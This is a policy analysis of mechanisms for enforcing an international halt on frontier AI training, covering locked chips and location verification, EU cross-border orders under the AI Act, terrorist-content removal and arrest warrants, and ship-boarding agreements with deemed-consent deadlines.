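where *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the side that cheats first wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cheating pays only if the first cheater has more than about a 74% chance of winning.

Locked chips could raise that chance. If one side had secretly unlocked its own chips, it could race ahead while the other side's remained locked, and it could refuse to sign the other side's renewals. With reporting alone, the other side could start racing as soon as it discovered the cheating. The values in the model are guesses, but this comparison does not depend on them. This is a problem for anyone who wants hardware to enforce a halt, because reporting alone would again leave enforcement to governments.

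### Military computing

Armed forces would have good reason to refuse chips that an enemy could let expire in wartime. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on data centres and call binding controls on military systems speculative. Among other problems, they do not know how to prevent an army from replacing a restricted chip with an unrestricted one once a war began. It would also be hard for a chip to detect whether the drone it controlled was dropping packages or bombs.

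An exemption for the armed forces would probably be unavoidable, but a government could then move a halted project to a military data centre. Trager and colleagues' certification plan has the same gap. FlexHEGs could narrow the gap by encrypting a model so that only approved chips could run it. The armed forces could then not continue training the halted model on exempt chips, although they could start again. Aarne and Petrie think governments may often be satisfied that their intelligence services could find the relevant military sites.

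### Trust in the lock

China would have to trust that an American chip contained no hidden means of control, and the United States would have to trust the same of a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the designs and having experts from both sides justify each choice. If that were not enough, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed.

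International staff would also watch the factories and test random samples of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. Combined with several other checks, this might deter cheating at the factories.

Physical protection after the sale is less certain, because proving an enclosure secure is harder than proving software secure. Aarne and Petrie concede that the enclosure could not at first be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. They propose keeping a register of chips and inspecting some at random. A hardware halt would therefore still depend partly on the host country letting inspectors in. A country with its own chip factories could also leave the system gradually by making chips without the lock.

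### Readiness in late 2026

Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version of flexHEGs was technically feasible, but thought that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres then planned.

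That goal looks unachievable with locks built into the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in December 2026, chips without locks would have stopped being useful for frontier development some time between 2030 and 2034.

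The most serious practical objection therefore concerns chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of them, then recall some and add the missing parts. Updating the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs on them, would be faster. Aarne and Petrie think an update could perhaps make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would need the manufacturer's help and rely on the limited physical security the chips already have. It is probably the only kind of chip licence that could be ready for an emergency in 2027, but a rival government would have little reason to trust it.

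In Finke's more favourable scenario, states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. But he bases his recommendations on a scenario without such hardware, in which great powers stay in an agreement mainly because they fear for their reputation.

US lawmakers were working on a simpler problem, finding out where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips and make manufacturers report suspected diversion to banned users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because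 no signal travels faster than light.

Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

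Location checks would make it more common for chips to prove their identity, which a licence also requires, but they would not let any government switch a chip off. The act also requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. Petrie and colleagues hoped that export controls would create demand for secure hardware that governments could later adapt to an international agreement. However, Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China. If Chinese laboratories train on Chinese chips, a lock on American chips will not stop them. For a lock to cover Chinese chips too, Chinese manufacturers would have to build in one that Washington could help control.

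## European Union orders that take effect in other member states

The European Union already has laws that make one country's decision take effect in another, and they do so in different ways. A national ban on an AI system can oblige the other member states to restrict it too (a mirroring duty). An order to remove terrorist content online directly binds a company in another member state. Under the European Arrest Warrant, a court in one state carries out another state's order to arrest a criminal suspect without re-examining its merits (mutual recognition).

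The EU has 27 member states. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes common laws and checks that governments apply them, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what those laws mean. The drafters of an AI treaty could not rely on either institution.

### A national ban on an AI system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems much like toys or machines, as products that must meet safety rules before anyone sells them in the single market. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, enforce many of these rules. The procedure for extending one authority's ban to the other states is set out in the European Commission's *Article 79*:

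1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority bans or restricts the system on its own national market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
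4. The Commission and the other authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach is a practice that the Act prohibits outright.
5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system on their own markets without undue delay.

An authority that never reviews the case has therefore in effect agreed to stop the product, whereas under deemed consent its silence would count as approval of the product.

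An objection sends the ban to the Commission for a decision rather than blocking it. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Every state must act if the Commission upholds the ban, and the first state must withdraw it if the Commission rejects it. A government trying to protect its own company could delay the others by three months in an ordinary case, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States or China could end a pause with a veto.

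The following example shows how long this takes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Suppose that on 11 January 2027 the Spanish authority finds that a company is selling an app that does this, built on another company's model, and orders the seller to correct it. The seller does nothing. The last column gives the dates for a system that breaks one of the Act's other rules.

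| Event | Prohibited app | Other breach |
|---|---|---|
| Spain orders a correction | 11 January | 11 January |
| The 15 working days run out | 1 February | 1 February |
| Spain bans the system and notifies the other states | 2 February | 2 February |
| The ban counts as justified if nobody objects | 4 March | 2 May |
| The Commission's deadline if somebody objects | 3 April | 2 August |

The prohibited app would face restrictions across the EU after about 52 days if nobody objected, and after about 82 if somebody did. For the other breach, the figures are 111 and 203 days. Japan took 289 days to put its chip controls into effect and the Netherlands took 329, so a duty to follow saves much time, but the process would still take weeks or months. Spain could give the company one day to correct the app instead of 15 working days, but it could not shorten the period for objections. Until the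 restrictions applied across the EU, the app could stay on sale in Portugal unless the Portuguese authority chose to act early.

These figures also leave out the evaluation before 11 January, for which the Act sets no deadline.

### The amendments of 2026

The 2026 amendments left Articles 79 to 81 unchanged but temporarily reduced the number of cases in which authorities can use them. An authority that notifies a ban must say which of the four grounds listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* applies: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, a fault in the technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, prohibited practices and transparency are the main grounds left.

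The postponement happened partly because member states had been late in setting up the national authorities that would apply the rules. A treaty on AI could face the same delay.

The safeguard procedure has applied only since 2 August 2026. A ban notified that day for an ordinary breach would not have counted as justified until November. The day counts above therefore come from the legal text, and the procedure may take longer in practice.

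### One enforcer for general-purpose models

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, so national authorities do not have to copy one another's decisions about them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Each decision applies in all 27 member states, and no government can veto it. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

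The amendments extend this arrangement to many finished products. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive power over most AI systems developed by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model. It has the same power over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would come under the AI Office because OpenAI develops both the product and the model. A travel agency's chatbot built on an OpenAI model would normally remain under a national authority.

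With a single enforcer, there is no wait for other states to follow, but enforcement depends on how quickly that enforcer acts. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to step in. The Office has up to four months to reply and need only say whether it intends to use its powers. It can also start a case on its own initiative. Because the Office's power is exclusive, the national authority apparently cannot ban the system at home while it waits. Under Article 79, it could have done so once the company's 15 working days had run out.

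Before the AI Office formally finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. If the company then disobeys an order, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day of delay. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would owe at most about $2.7 million a day, on top of any fine. A frontier developer might choose to pay that for a few weeks' lead.

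None of these powers is well suited to halting a training run. The Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so a laboratory in Paris could keep training a model that the Commission would not let it sell. The Commission can at most close the European market to a laboratory in California or Beijing. Hassabis's plan for American standards has the same limitation.

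### Removing terrorist content within an hour

The fastest of the three arrangements is Regulation 2021/784, usually called the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which has applied since June 2022. It lets an authority in any member state order a company in any other member state to take down terrorist content. It covers companies that store material for their users, such as social networks and file-sharing sites.

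Suppose the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, finds bomb-making instructions on a file-sharing site whose owner is based in Ireland. It sends a removal order directly to the company and a copy to the Irish authority. The company then has one hour to remove the file or block access to it throughout the EU. The order stands unless the Irish authority finds within 72 hours that it seriously or manifestly breaches the Regulation or fundamental rights. If the authority finds such a breach, the order loses its force and the company must restore the file.

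The company and the person who posted the file can also request this check within 48 hours, and the Irish authority then has 72 hours from the request to decide. Except in an emergency, a company that has never had an order from the BKA gets 12 hours' advance notice of the procedure, so its first order may take 13 hours to carry out.

An EU order that takes effect directly in another member state removes two of the six steps in cross-border enforcement: the foreign state's decision and the domestic legal order. Ireland does not issue its own order because the German order already binds the company. Irish officials can still overrule the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, but only after the file has gone.

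Authorities were slow to start using the power, and several member states had not named an authority to use it even after the law was in force. In January 2023, the European Commission sent formal warnings to governments for failing to meet their obligations. More states then named an authority, and the European Commission (2024) reported that 11 of the cases were closed by 21 December. By the end of 2023, 23 member states had named an authority that could issue removal orders, but the Commission knew of only about 349 orders, from six states.

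Germany has since used the power more than those early numbers suggest. The BKA issued 482 orders in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). The number fell because companies were removing more material after referrals, which are requests without legal force. The threat of an order may have made companies more willing to cooperate, although the German figures are not enough to prove it.

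Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that 203 of the 245 orders in 2025 went to companies outside Germany, and that companies failed to carry out only 0.8% of the total, or about two orders. That figure does not show how many of the others met the one-hour deadline. Ireland's police issued one order that year, and the content was removed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

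Most of the harm from this speed falls on the people whose posts are removed. A company with an hour to act has little time to check whether a video is propaganda or a news report about it. According to VUB's *Regulating online terrorist content*, a user who wants to contest the order itself must sue in the state that issued it. A Portuguese journalist, for example, might need a lawyer in Hungary. The 72-hour check by the authority in the company's own state is meant to catch the worst mistakes without the expense of a foreign lawsuit.

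The owner of a halted training run can restore it, as with a deleted file. The laboratory saves a checkpoint, switches off the machines and resumes later if the order turns out to be wrong. The loss is mainly time on expensive hardware. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 72 hours would cost $14.4 million. That is a large loss, but a frontier developer could survive it, and a state that issued a mistaken order could afford to pay compensation.

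The compliance record is much weaker evidence about whether a government would let a foreign order stop its leading AI company. No member state wants to host bomb-making instructions, and most sites lose nothing by deleting them. The BKA can also inspect the file before it sends the order, while a foreign regulator usually cannot inspect a training run.

### Surrendering a suspect

Governments may have strong reasons to resist orders in criminal cases, particularly when the suspect is one of their own citizens. The European Arrest Warrant, which EU governments agreed in June 2002 and began to use in 2004, replaced extradition between member states. Extradition requests usually passed through ministries, and a minister could refuse them for political reasons. With the warrant, a judge or an independent prosecutor sends a standard form to a counterpart in the other state, who must carry it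 out unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

Ministers take no part in the decision, and the receiving court does not examine the evidence against the suspect. For 32 categories of serious crime, including terrorism and human trafficking, the court also does not check whether the conduct is a crime under its own law, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state that wants the suspect.

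The deadlines are strict on paper. If the suspect agrees to go, the court should decide within 10 days of that consent. Otherwise it has 60 days from the arrest, which it may extend by 30 in exceptional cases. The police then have 10 days to hand the suspect over.

Extradition took about a year on average before the warrant, by the Commission's own rough estimate. The figures since then are far lower.

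| Year | Average days, with consent | Average days, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21.26 | 72.45 |
| 2021 | 20.14 | 53.72 |
| 2022 | 20.48 | 57.72 |
| 2023 | 19.93 | 60.12 |

The figures for 2020 come from Agence Europe's *Member States' judicial authorities issued 14,789 European arrest warrants in 2021*, and the later ones from the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025). If cases took roughly a year under the old system, the warrant cut the time for a contested case by about five-sixths and for an uncontested one by more than nine-tenths. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure did not come from the same questionnaire and only 21 states supplied times for 2023.

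Surrenders under the European Arrest Warrant have not kept getting faster. An earlier Commission report, reproduced by EU Monitor, gave averages of 16.41 days when the person consented to surrender and 45.12 days when they did not. In 2023, cases without consent took an average of 15 days longer.

Differences between countries are larger than any change over time. In 2023, cases in which the suspect consented to surrender took less than half a day on average in Luxembourg and 38 days in Lithuania. Without consent, they took 20 days in Romania and 160 in Ireland. Ireland's average the year before was 309 days, which it attributed mostly to absconding suspects, questions referred to the Court of Justice and appeals that had to wait for similar cases. All these courts work under the same deadlines, so a deadline in a shared law evidently leaves a great deal to national procedure. Courts in 14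 states missed the 90-day limit 258 times in 2023, and Germany and France accounted for three-quarters of those cases.

The averages also count only the time after arrest, so they leave out the time police spent looking for suspects. Member states issued 14,071 warrants in 2023, but police arrested 7,555 people, some of them on warrants from earlier years; many suspects were hard to find. Searching for a hidden training run would cause the same delay.

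### Grounds for refusal

Courts refused to carry out 1,054 European arrest warrants in 2023, a year in which about 7,330 surrender proceedings began. In 408 of those refusals, the person already had a sentence to serve and was a citizen or resident of the arresting country, or was staying there, and that country enforced the sentence itself. An AI agreement could similarly require a government that refused to carry out a foreign order to halt the project by its own order.

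Another 189 refusals concerned people convicted in their absence, and 54 concerned conduct that was not a crime in the receiving state. The best-known example of a refusal on the second ground involved Carles Puigdemont, the former president of Catalonia. Spain wanted to try him for rebellion and misuse of public funds after the Catalan independence referendum of 2017. German police arrested him on 25 March 2018. On 12 July, a court in Schleswig-Holstein agreed to surrender him on the public funds charge but refused on the rebellion charge. It found that his conduct did not amount to the nearest German offence, high treason, which requires a certain degree of violence. Spain did not want him on the lesser charge alone and withdrew the warrant a week later.

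Rebellion is not among the 32 categories, so the German court could compare the two countries' laws. The AI equivalent would be a stop order based on a danger that only one of the two countries recognised in law. Kyle Chan and Paul Triolo disagree over whether a quiet intrusion into a data portal should count as a serious incident. If each government wrote a different answer into its statutes, that disagreement could lead to a case like Puigdemont's.

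The Puigdemont case was slow and contentious because it was politically sensitive, but the court had a legal ground for its partial refusal. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company would look for a similar ground and would find one in a vague trigger.

Courts may also refuse if they doubt that the other state will treat the suspect fairly, even though the 2002 law does not list this as an exception. In *Aranyosi and Căldăraru*, in 2016, the Court of Justice allowed refusal where prison conditions create a real risk of inhuman treatment. In *LM*, in July 2018, it extended this reasoning to judicial independence, after an Irish court asked whether it had to send a suspected drug trafficker to Poland, where the government had gained more influence over judges.

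The Court of Justice replied with a two-stage test. The Irish court first had to decide whether general weaknesses in Poland's judiciary put fair trials at risk. If they did, the court then had to examine whether this particular man faced that risk, given his situation and the charges against him. In 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed that general distrust of Poland was not enough to refuse a warrant. It did so in two Dutch cases, in which judges had asked whether Poland's problems had become serious enough for them to stop recognising Polish warrants altogether.

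In *LM*, the Irish courts applied the test and ordered the man's surrender, although the case is often cited as a refusal. The Irish Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2019, about two and a half years after his arrest. Refusals on grounds of fundamental rights are rare. Courts reported 86 in 2021, 59 in 2022 and 39 in 2023, although the number rose in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information on the practical operation* (2026). Raising the objection can therefore delay a surrender, even though it rarely prevents one.

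Mutual recognition depends on a presumption that other states act in good faith, with exceptions narrow enough that courts rarely use them. EU members can defend that presumption because they have accepted the same charter of rights and the same court. It would be much harder for American officials to presume good faith in a Chinese order to stop an American project, or for Chinese officials to presume it in an American order. If the state receiving an order first had to investigate the other government's motives, it would again be deciding whether to enforce each order, with the delays that involves.

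The Court of Justice has also limited who may issue a warrant. Since 2019 it has not accepted warrants from prosecutors whom a justice minister can instruct in individual cases. An AI treaty would need to settle whether a minister's stop order should take effect automatically, as an independent regulator's would. If only independent regulators' orders had that effect, some countries would have to reorganise their regulators before they could send one.

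### Shared law, direct contact and later review

Common legislation saves the most time, because parliaments have finished their part before any case begins. This works best when the law applies directly, as the AI Act and the Terrorist Content Online Regulation do. Member states had to write the law behind the European arrest warrant into 27 national systems, and many did it badly. The European Commission eventually sent warnings to every member state except Denmark, and it reports that proceedings against 14 of them were still open in December 2025, 23 years after the law was adopted. An AI treaty would have no equivalent of the Commission to take action against governments that wrote faulty statutes.

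Direct contact bypasses ministries and embassies. The BKA writes to the company, and a Spanish judge writes to a German judge. Shared services help when a file is incomplete. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, notes that member states can use PERCI, a platform run by the EU's police agency Europol, to apply the rules on terrorist content. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, handled 981 arrest warrant cases in 2024, and its *European Arrest Warrant* describes many of the requests as urgent questions before a court hearing. In 2023, courts refused 36 warrants because additional information they had requested did not arrive.

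The shared court is useful mainly in the thousands of cases that never reach it, because judges in every member state already know what the rules mean and can expect the others to interpret them the same way. It does less to speed up any single case. The urgent reference in *LM*, for example, took about four months, which is longer than most contested surrenders take.

The order of events matters at least as much. A company deletes a file before the Irish authority reviews the German order. The arrest warrant has a similar feature, which the averages don't show. On the first day, police detain the suspect or a court imposes conditions to prevent escape, so the suspect is less able to disappear during the 60 days the court can take to decide. Article 79 lacks this feature, since a system that Spain has banned may stay on sale elsewhere until the objection period ends. The MIRI draft lacks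 it too, because the machines keep running during its consultation periods.

An AI agreement could follow the same sequence as the arrest warrant, requiring a provisional pause as soon as a valid order arrived and then a review in the host state. The review would have to be far quicker than a criminal court's, because idling the same 100,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days would cost $288 million at the price assumed above, compared with $14.4 million for 72 hours. A rival would also be more tempted to send a false order if it could cause a two-month delay.

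States can have some of these advantages without a common court. The United Kingdom left the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice when it left the EU, but the two sides agreed on a surrender procedure that closely resembles the European arrest warrant. Ireland alone issued 57 warrants under that agreement in 2023. But British and Irish courts had already worked with the European arrest warrant for about 16 years, and neither government regards the other as a strategic rival. Rivals without a shared court have accepted fixed deadlines in arms control treaties, but those deadlines mostly apply to answers and inspections, and the treaties do not let one state give orders to a company in the other.

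## Ship-boarding agreements with a two-hour deadline

Even without a shared court, a government can let another state's officers act on something under its authority, and it can promise in advance to answer their requests quickly. Between 2004 and 2010, the United States signed eleven agreements of this kind for boarding merchant ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Under several of them, a government that doesn't answer a request within two hours is deemed to have consented. The enforcing state can then board the ship, whereas under the earlier version of the MIRI treaty it was a laboratory that could go ahead with a training run if it received no answer.

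On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, a ship is generally subject only to its flag state, the country where it is registered. A foreign navy may board without permission in a few cases, such as piracy or a ship with no nationality. Otherwise it needs the flag state's permission, as the Arms Control Association explains. Before 2004 the US Navy had to seek that permission through diplomatic channels, which experts in a Southeast Missourian report called time-consuming.

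### The So San

In December 2002 American intelligence tipped off the Spanish navy about the So San, a freighter from North Korea. The frigate Navarra stopped it in the Arabian Sea. The ship's nationality was in dispute, so the Spanish sailors could lawfully board it without a flag state's permission. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says they found 15 missiles and handed the ship over to American authorities.

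Yemen then announced it had bought the missiles, and no international rule prohibited the sale. The US government decided it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo. Within days it let the So San sail on to Yemen.

A quicker boarding would not have changed the result, because the sailors had already found the missiles and no law prohibited their delivery. Inspectors who found a dangerous model at a data centre would face the same problem if the host country's law gave no official the power to suspend the training run.

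The Congressional Research Service (2008) traces the Proliferation Security Initiative partly to the legal gaps in the So San case. President George W. Bush announced the initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Its participants cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials, but they have not signed a common treaty. The National Academies point out that such informal arrangements create no new legal authority. The boarding agreements do create new authority because they are binding. The American government modelled them on its agreements for boarding ships suspected of drug smuggling.

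### A request to Liberia

Liberia signed the first boarding agreement on 11 February 2004. At the time, it had the world's second-largest ship registry, and it now has the largest by tonnage, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*. Many foreign shipowners choose its flag for the low fees and light regulation. A company in Reston, Virginia, manages the registry, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2004).

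Suppose an American destroyer in the Indian Ocean is following a Liberian-flagged freighter that may be carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. The request would go through five steps:

1. The United States asks to board and explains why it suspects the ship.
2. The request reaches the registry company, which can give consent as Liberia's agent, according to MarineLink.
3. The company checks whether the ship is really Liberian.
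4. If it is, the company permits the boarding or refuses it.
5. If two hours pass without a response, the United States may treat the silence as consent.

The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004), another agreement in the series, requires "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a ship is carrying weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or related materials. The request should give the basis for the suspicion, the ship's position and identifying details. Each government must keep a contact point that can respond at any time. Once the flag state confirms the ship's nationality, it can search the ship itself, let the other state search it, carry out a joint search or refuse.

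The *Ship Boarding Agreement with Mongolia* (2007) has the same two-hour limit as Liberia's. If Mongolia does not respond in time, the United States "will be deemed to have been authorized to board the suspect vessel". The boarding team may inspect documents, question people and search the ship. If it finds evidence of smuggling, it may hold the ship, cargo and crew until the Mongolian authorities send instructions.

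Mongolia keeps the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew, although it may waive that right and let American law apply. A government that misses the deadline has therefore permitted a search and a temporary detention, but it can still decide what happens to the cargo and crew. If it has no law against the cargo, the case could end as the So San's did.

The Marshall Islands conceded slightly less, because its deemed-consent clause covers documents, questioning and a search but does not mention detention. If a team boarded after hours without a reply and found centrifuge parts, it would presumably still have to reach a Marshall Islands official before it could hold the ship.

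### Different answers to silence

The time allowed for an answer varies less than the consequence of missing it.

| Agreement | Time to answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 2004 | 2 hours | Boarding may go ahead |
| Panama, 2004 | 2 hours | Boarding may go ahead |
| Marshall Islands, 2004 | 4 hours from acknowledging the request | Boarding may go ahead |
| Croatia, 2005 | 4 hours from receiving a written request | No boarding |
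| Belize, 2005 | 2 hours from acknowledging the request | The other state must try to make contact, and may board if it cannot |
| Mongolia, 2007 | 2 hours from receiving the request | Boarding may go ahead |
| Bahamas, 2008 | 2 hours from the request, to confirm nationality | No stated right to board |

Under the Marshall Islands agreement, the four hours begin only when the flag state acknowledges the request. It must do so immediately, but if an official ignored the request, the four hours would never begin and the navy would not get permission to board. The Mongolian agreement avoids this problem by counting from receipt of the request. An AI agreement should do the same, and use a delivery method that lets the sender prove when the request arrived.

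Belize agreed that its silence would count as consent, but only in stages. Under the *Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005), the Belizean authority has up to two hours to acknowledge a request and two more to answer it. If it stays silent, the United States must call to ask why. An American team may board to check the ship's papers only if nobody can be reached, and may search the ship once satisfied that it is Belizean. Belize may also ask for more time, with no stated limit, so an official could delay a boarding without refusing it.

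The *Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia* (2005) forbids boarding without Croatia's "express written authorization", except where international law otherwise allows it. Croatia must also be satisfied that the information behind the suspicion is reliable enough, and it may attach conditions to its consent. If Croatian officials missed the four-hour deadline to respond, they would break the agreement, but the American sailors would still have to wait for authorization.

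The *Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) gives the Bahamas two hours to confirm or deny a ship's nationality, but requires only its best efforts to answer quickly when asked for permission to board. The boarding state must provide effective recourse for losses if its suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the boarding. The agreement was still not in force in February 2011, two and a half years after signing.

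Other agreements took effect sooner. The Marshall Islands and the United States applied theirs provisionally from the day they signed it, about three months before it formally entered into force. Croatia's took 21 months to enter into force, and the contact details needed to make its four-hour deadline useful came later still. A cable from the US embassy in Zagreb, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007), passed on the names and telephone numbers of Croatian officers 133 days after the agreement took effect.

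### The four-hour option

In October 2005 states meeting in London adopted a wider version of the same idea. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005) amends a 1988 treaty on violence against ships. The protocol makes it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction by sea in many circumstances, which partly fills the gap in the So San case. Article 8bis sets out a procedure for boarding another member's ships.

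Under Article 8bis, boarding normally needs the flag state's express permission. A state may notify the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, that it accepts deemed consent, which lets other members board its ships if it does not respond within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm a ship's nationality. The state can withdraw this notification at any time. The clause applies only to states that opt in, but some lawyers criticise it for weakening the flag state's authority.

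An AI treaty could copy this structure and let cautious governments join without accepting deemed consent. But the governments most likely to opt in to it would be those with no frontier laboratory to protect.

In a 2018 declaration, included in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), Denmark said that by authorising a boarding it only gives up the right to complain that the other state has infringed its sovereignty. Danish officials cannot authorise another country to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. On this reading, the boarding state's powers must come from its own law.

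### A thin public record

Governments have published very little about how they use the agreements, and there is no public count of requests, replies or boardings that followed two hours without a reply. When MaltaToday asked how many requests the United States had made to board Maltese ships, the Armed Forces of Malta replied that the figure was confidential (*AFM withholds US ship-boarding information*, 2009). Officials may know much more than the public, because the published agreements require the two governments to consult on how well the agreements are working, in most cases at least once a year.

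In one case that became public, American officials said in 2011 that Belize had given the US Navy permission to board the M/V Light, a Belizean-flagged ship they suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. The captain refused to let the sailors aboard, and they did not force their way on. An American destroyer stayed nearby, and after several days the ship turned back to North Korea. Belize answered the request, so the case did not test deemed consent. Its permission did not by itself make the crew comply, though the shipment apparently never arrived.

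It is also uncertain how much the agreements changed. Analysts in a Taipei Times (2004) report thought the Liberian agreement gave a legal basis to boardings that were already taking place. If so, comparing two hours with a slow diplomatic request exaggerates the time saved. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) includes early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure.

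The agreements' coverage is easier to measure than how often they are used. The U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) claimed that more than half of the world's commercial fleet was subject to these boarding procedures, including the ships of other countries in the initiative. The U.S. Naval Institute cited a similar figure as a weakness, since smugglers could use the other half. The agreements show that governments will accept a deadline of a few hours in a treaty, but not how often the deadline has made a difference.

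### Ships and data centres

Two hours is a short wait when the target is a ship. A freighter at 15 knots travels 30 nautical miles in that time, but the destroyer can follow it and its cargo becomes no more dangerous. In the same two hours, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could get nearly three-quarters of the way to the MIRI limit. If someone in the host government warned the laboratory, it could also send a copy of its model abroad before the deadline, since a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

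A ship is also one object with a registration number, and a boarding team that controls the ship controls everything on it. A training run may use data centres in several countries, and the requesting government may not know where they all are. The inspectors' findings will also be harder to interpret. Sailors can recognise a missile, but judging whether a model is dangerous may take weeks of testing.

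A bigger difference is whether the requesting state can reach the target without the other state's help. Once it has permission, the US Navy can put an armed team on a Liberian-flagged freighter on its own. A data centre is on the host state's territory, and even under arms control treaties that provide for access to suspected sites, inspectors depend on the host to let them in. Deemed consent might give American officials a legal right to halt a run in China, but they would still need Chinese police or the Chinese operator to switch off the machines.

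Liberia also has little reason to protect a suspicious cargo. It earns fees for registering the ship but gains nothing from the centrifuge parts, and refusing could damage its relations with Washington. A country with a frontier laboratory, by contrast, may see the project as a source of wealth and military strength. Its government would be watching for a request and would answer well before the deadline, and all seven agreements in the table allow it to refuse. Deemed consent helps when a government is slow, hard to reach or unwilling to approve a boarding openly, but not when it objects.

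None of the eleven agreements is with a rival great power. The duties are formally reciprocal, so Mongolia, a landlocked country, could ask to search American ships, but the United States risks little by accepting that. If the United States signed a similar clause with China, each government would have to expect requests about projects it valued.

The ship model could still work in countries that host data centres but have little interest in a particular training run. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Iceland and rents it to a laboratory from a third country. Iceland could agree that the US government may order the company to cut off a dangerous run unless Icelandic officials object within two hours. The company could do this remotely, and Iceland's silence would remove the legal objection, much as in the Danish reading of a boarding permission. If an Icelandic company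 owned the data centre instead, the US government would have no way to use the permission that Iceland's silence gave it.

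## Arms control clauses with fixed deadlines

Unlike the ship-boarding agreements, two arms control agreements set deadlines for rival great powers, and the United States, Russia and China accepted both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection in any other member's territory, but no member is known to have demanded one. The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 let a single participant bring back UN sanctions on Iran after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, a mechanism known as snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025.

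### From a demand to access

The convention bans chemical weapons and has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has a Director-General and an Executive Council of 41 member states. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* contains the rules for challenge inspections, and the same site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the detailed timetable.

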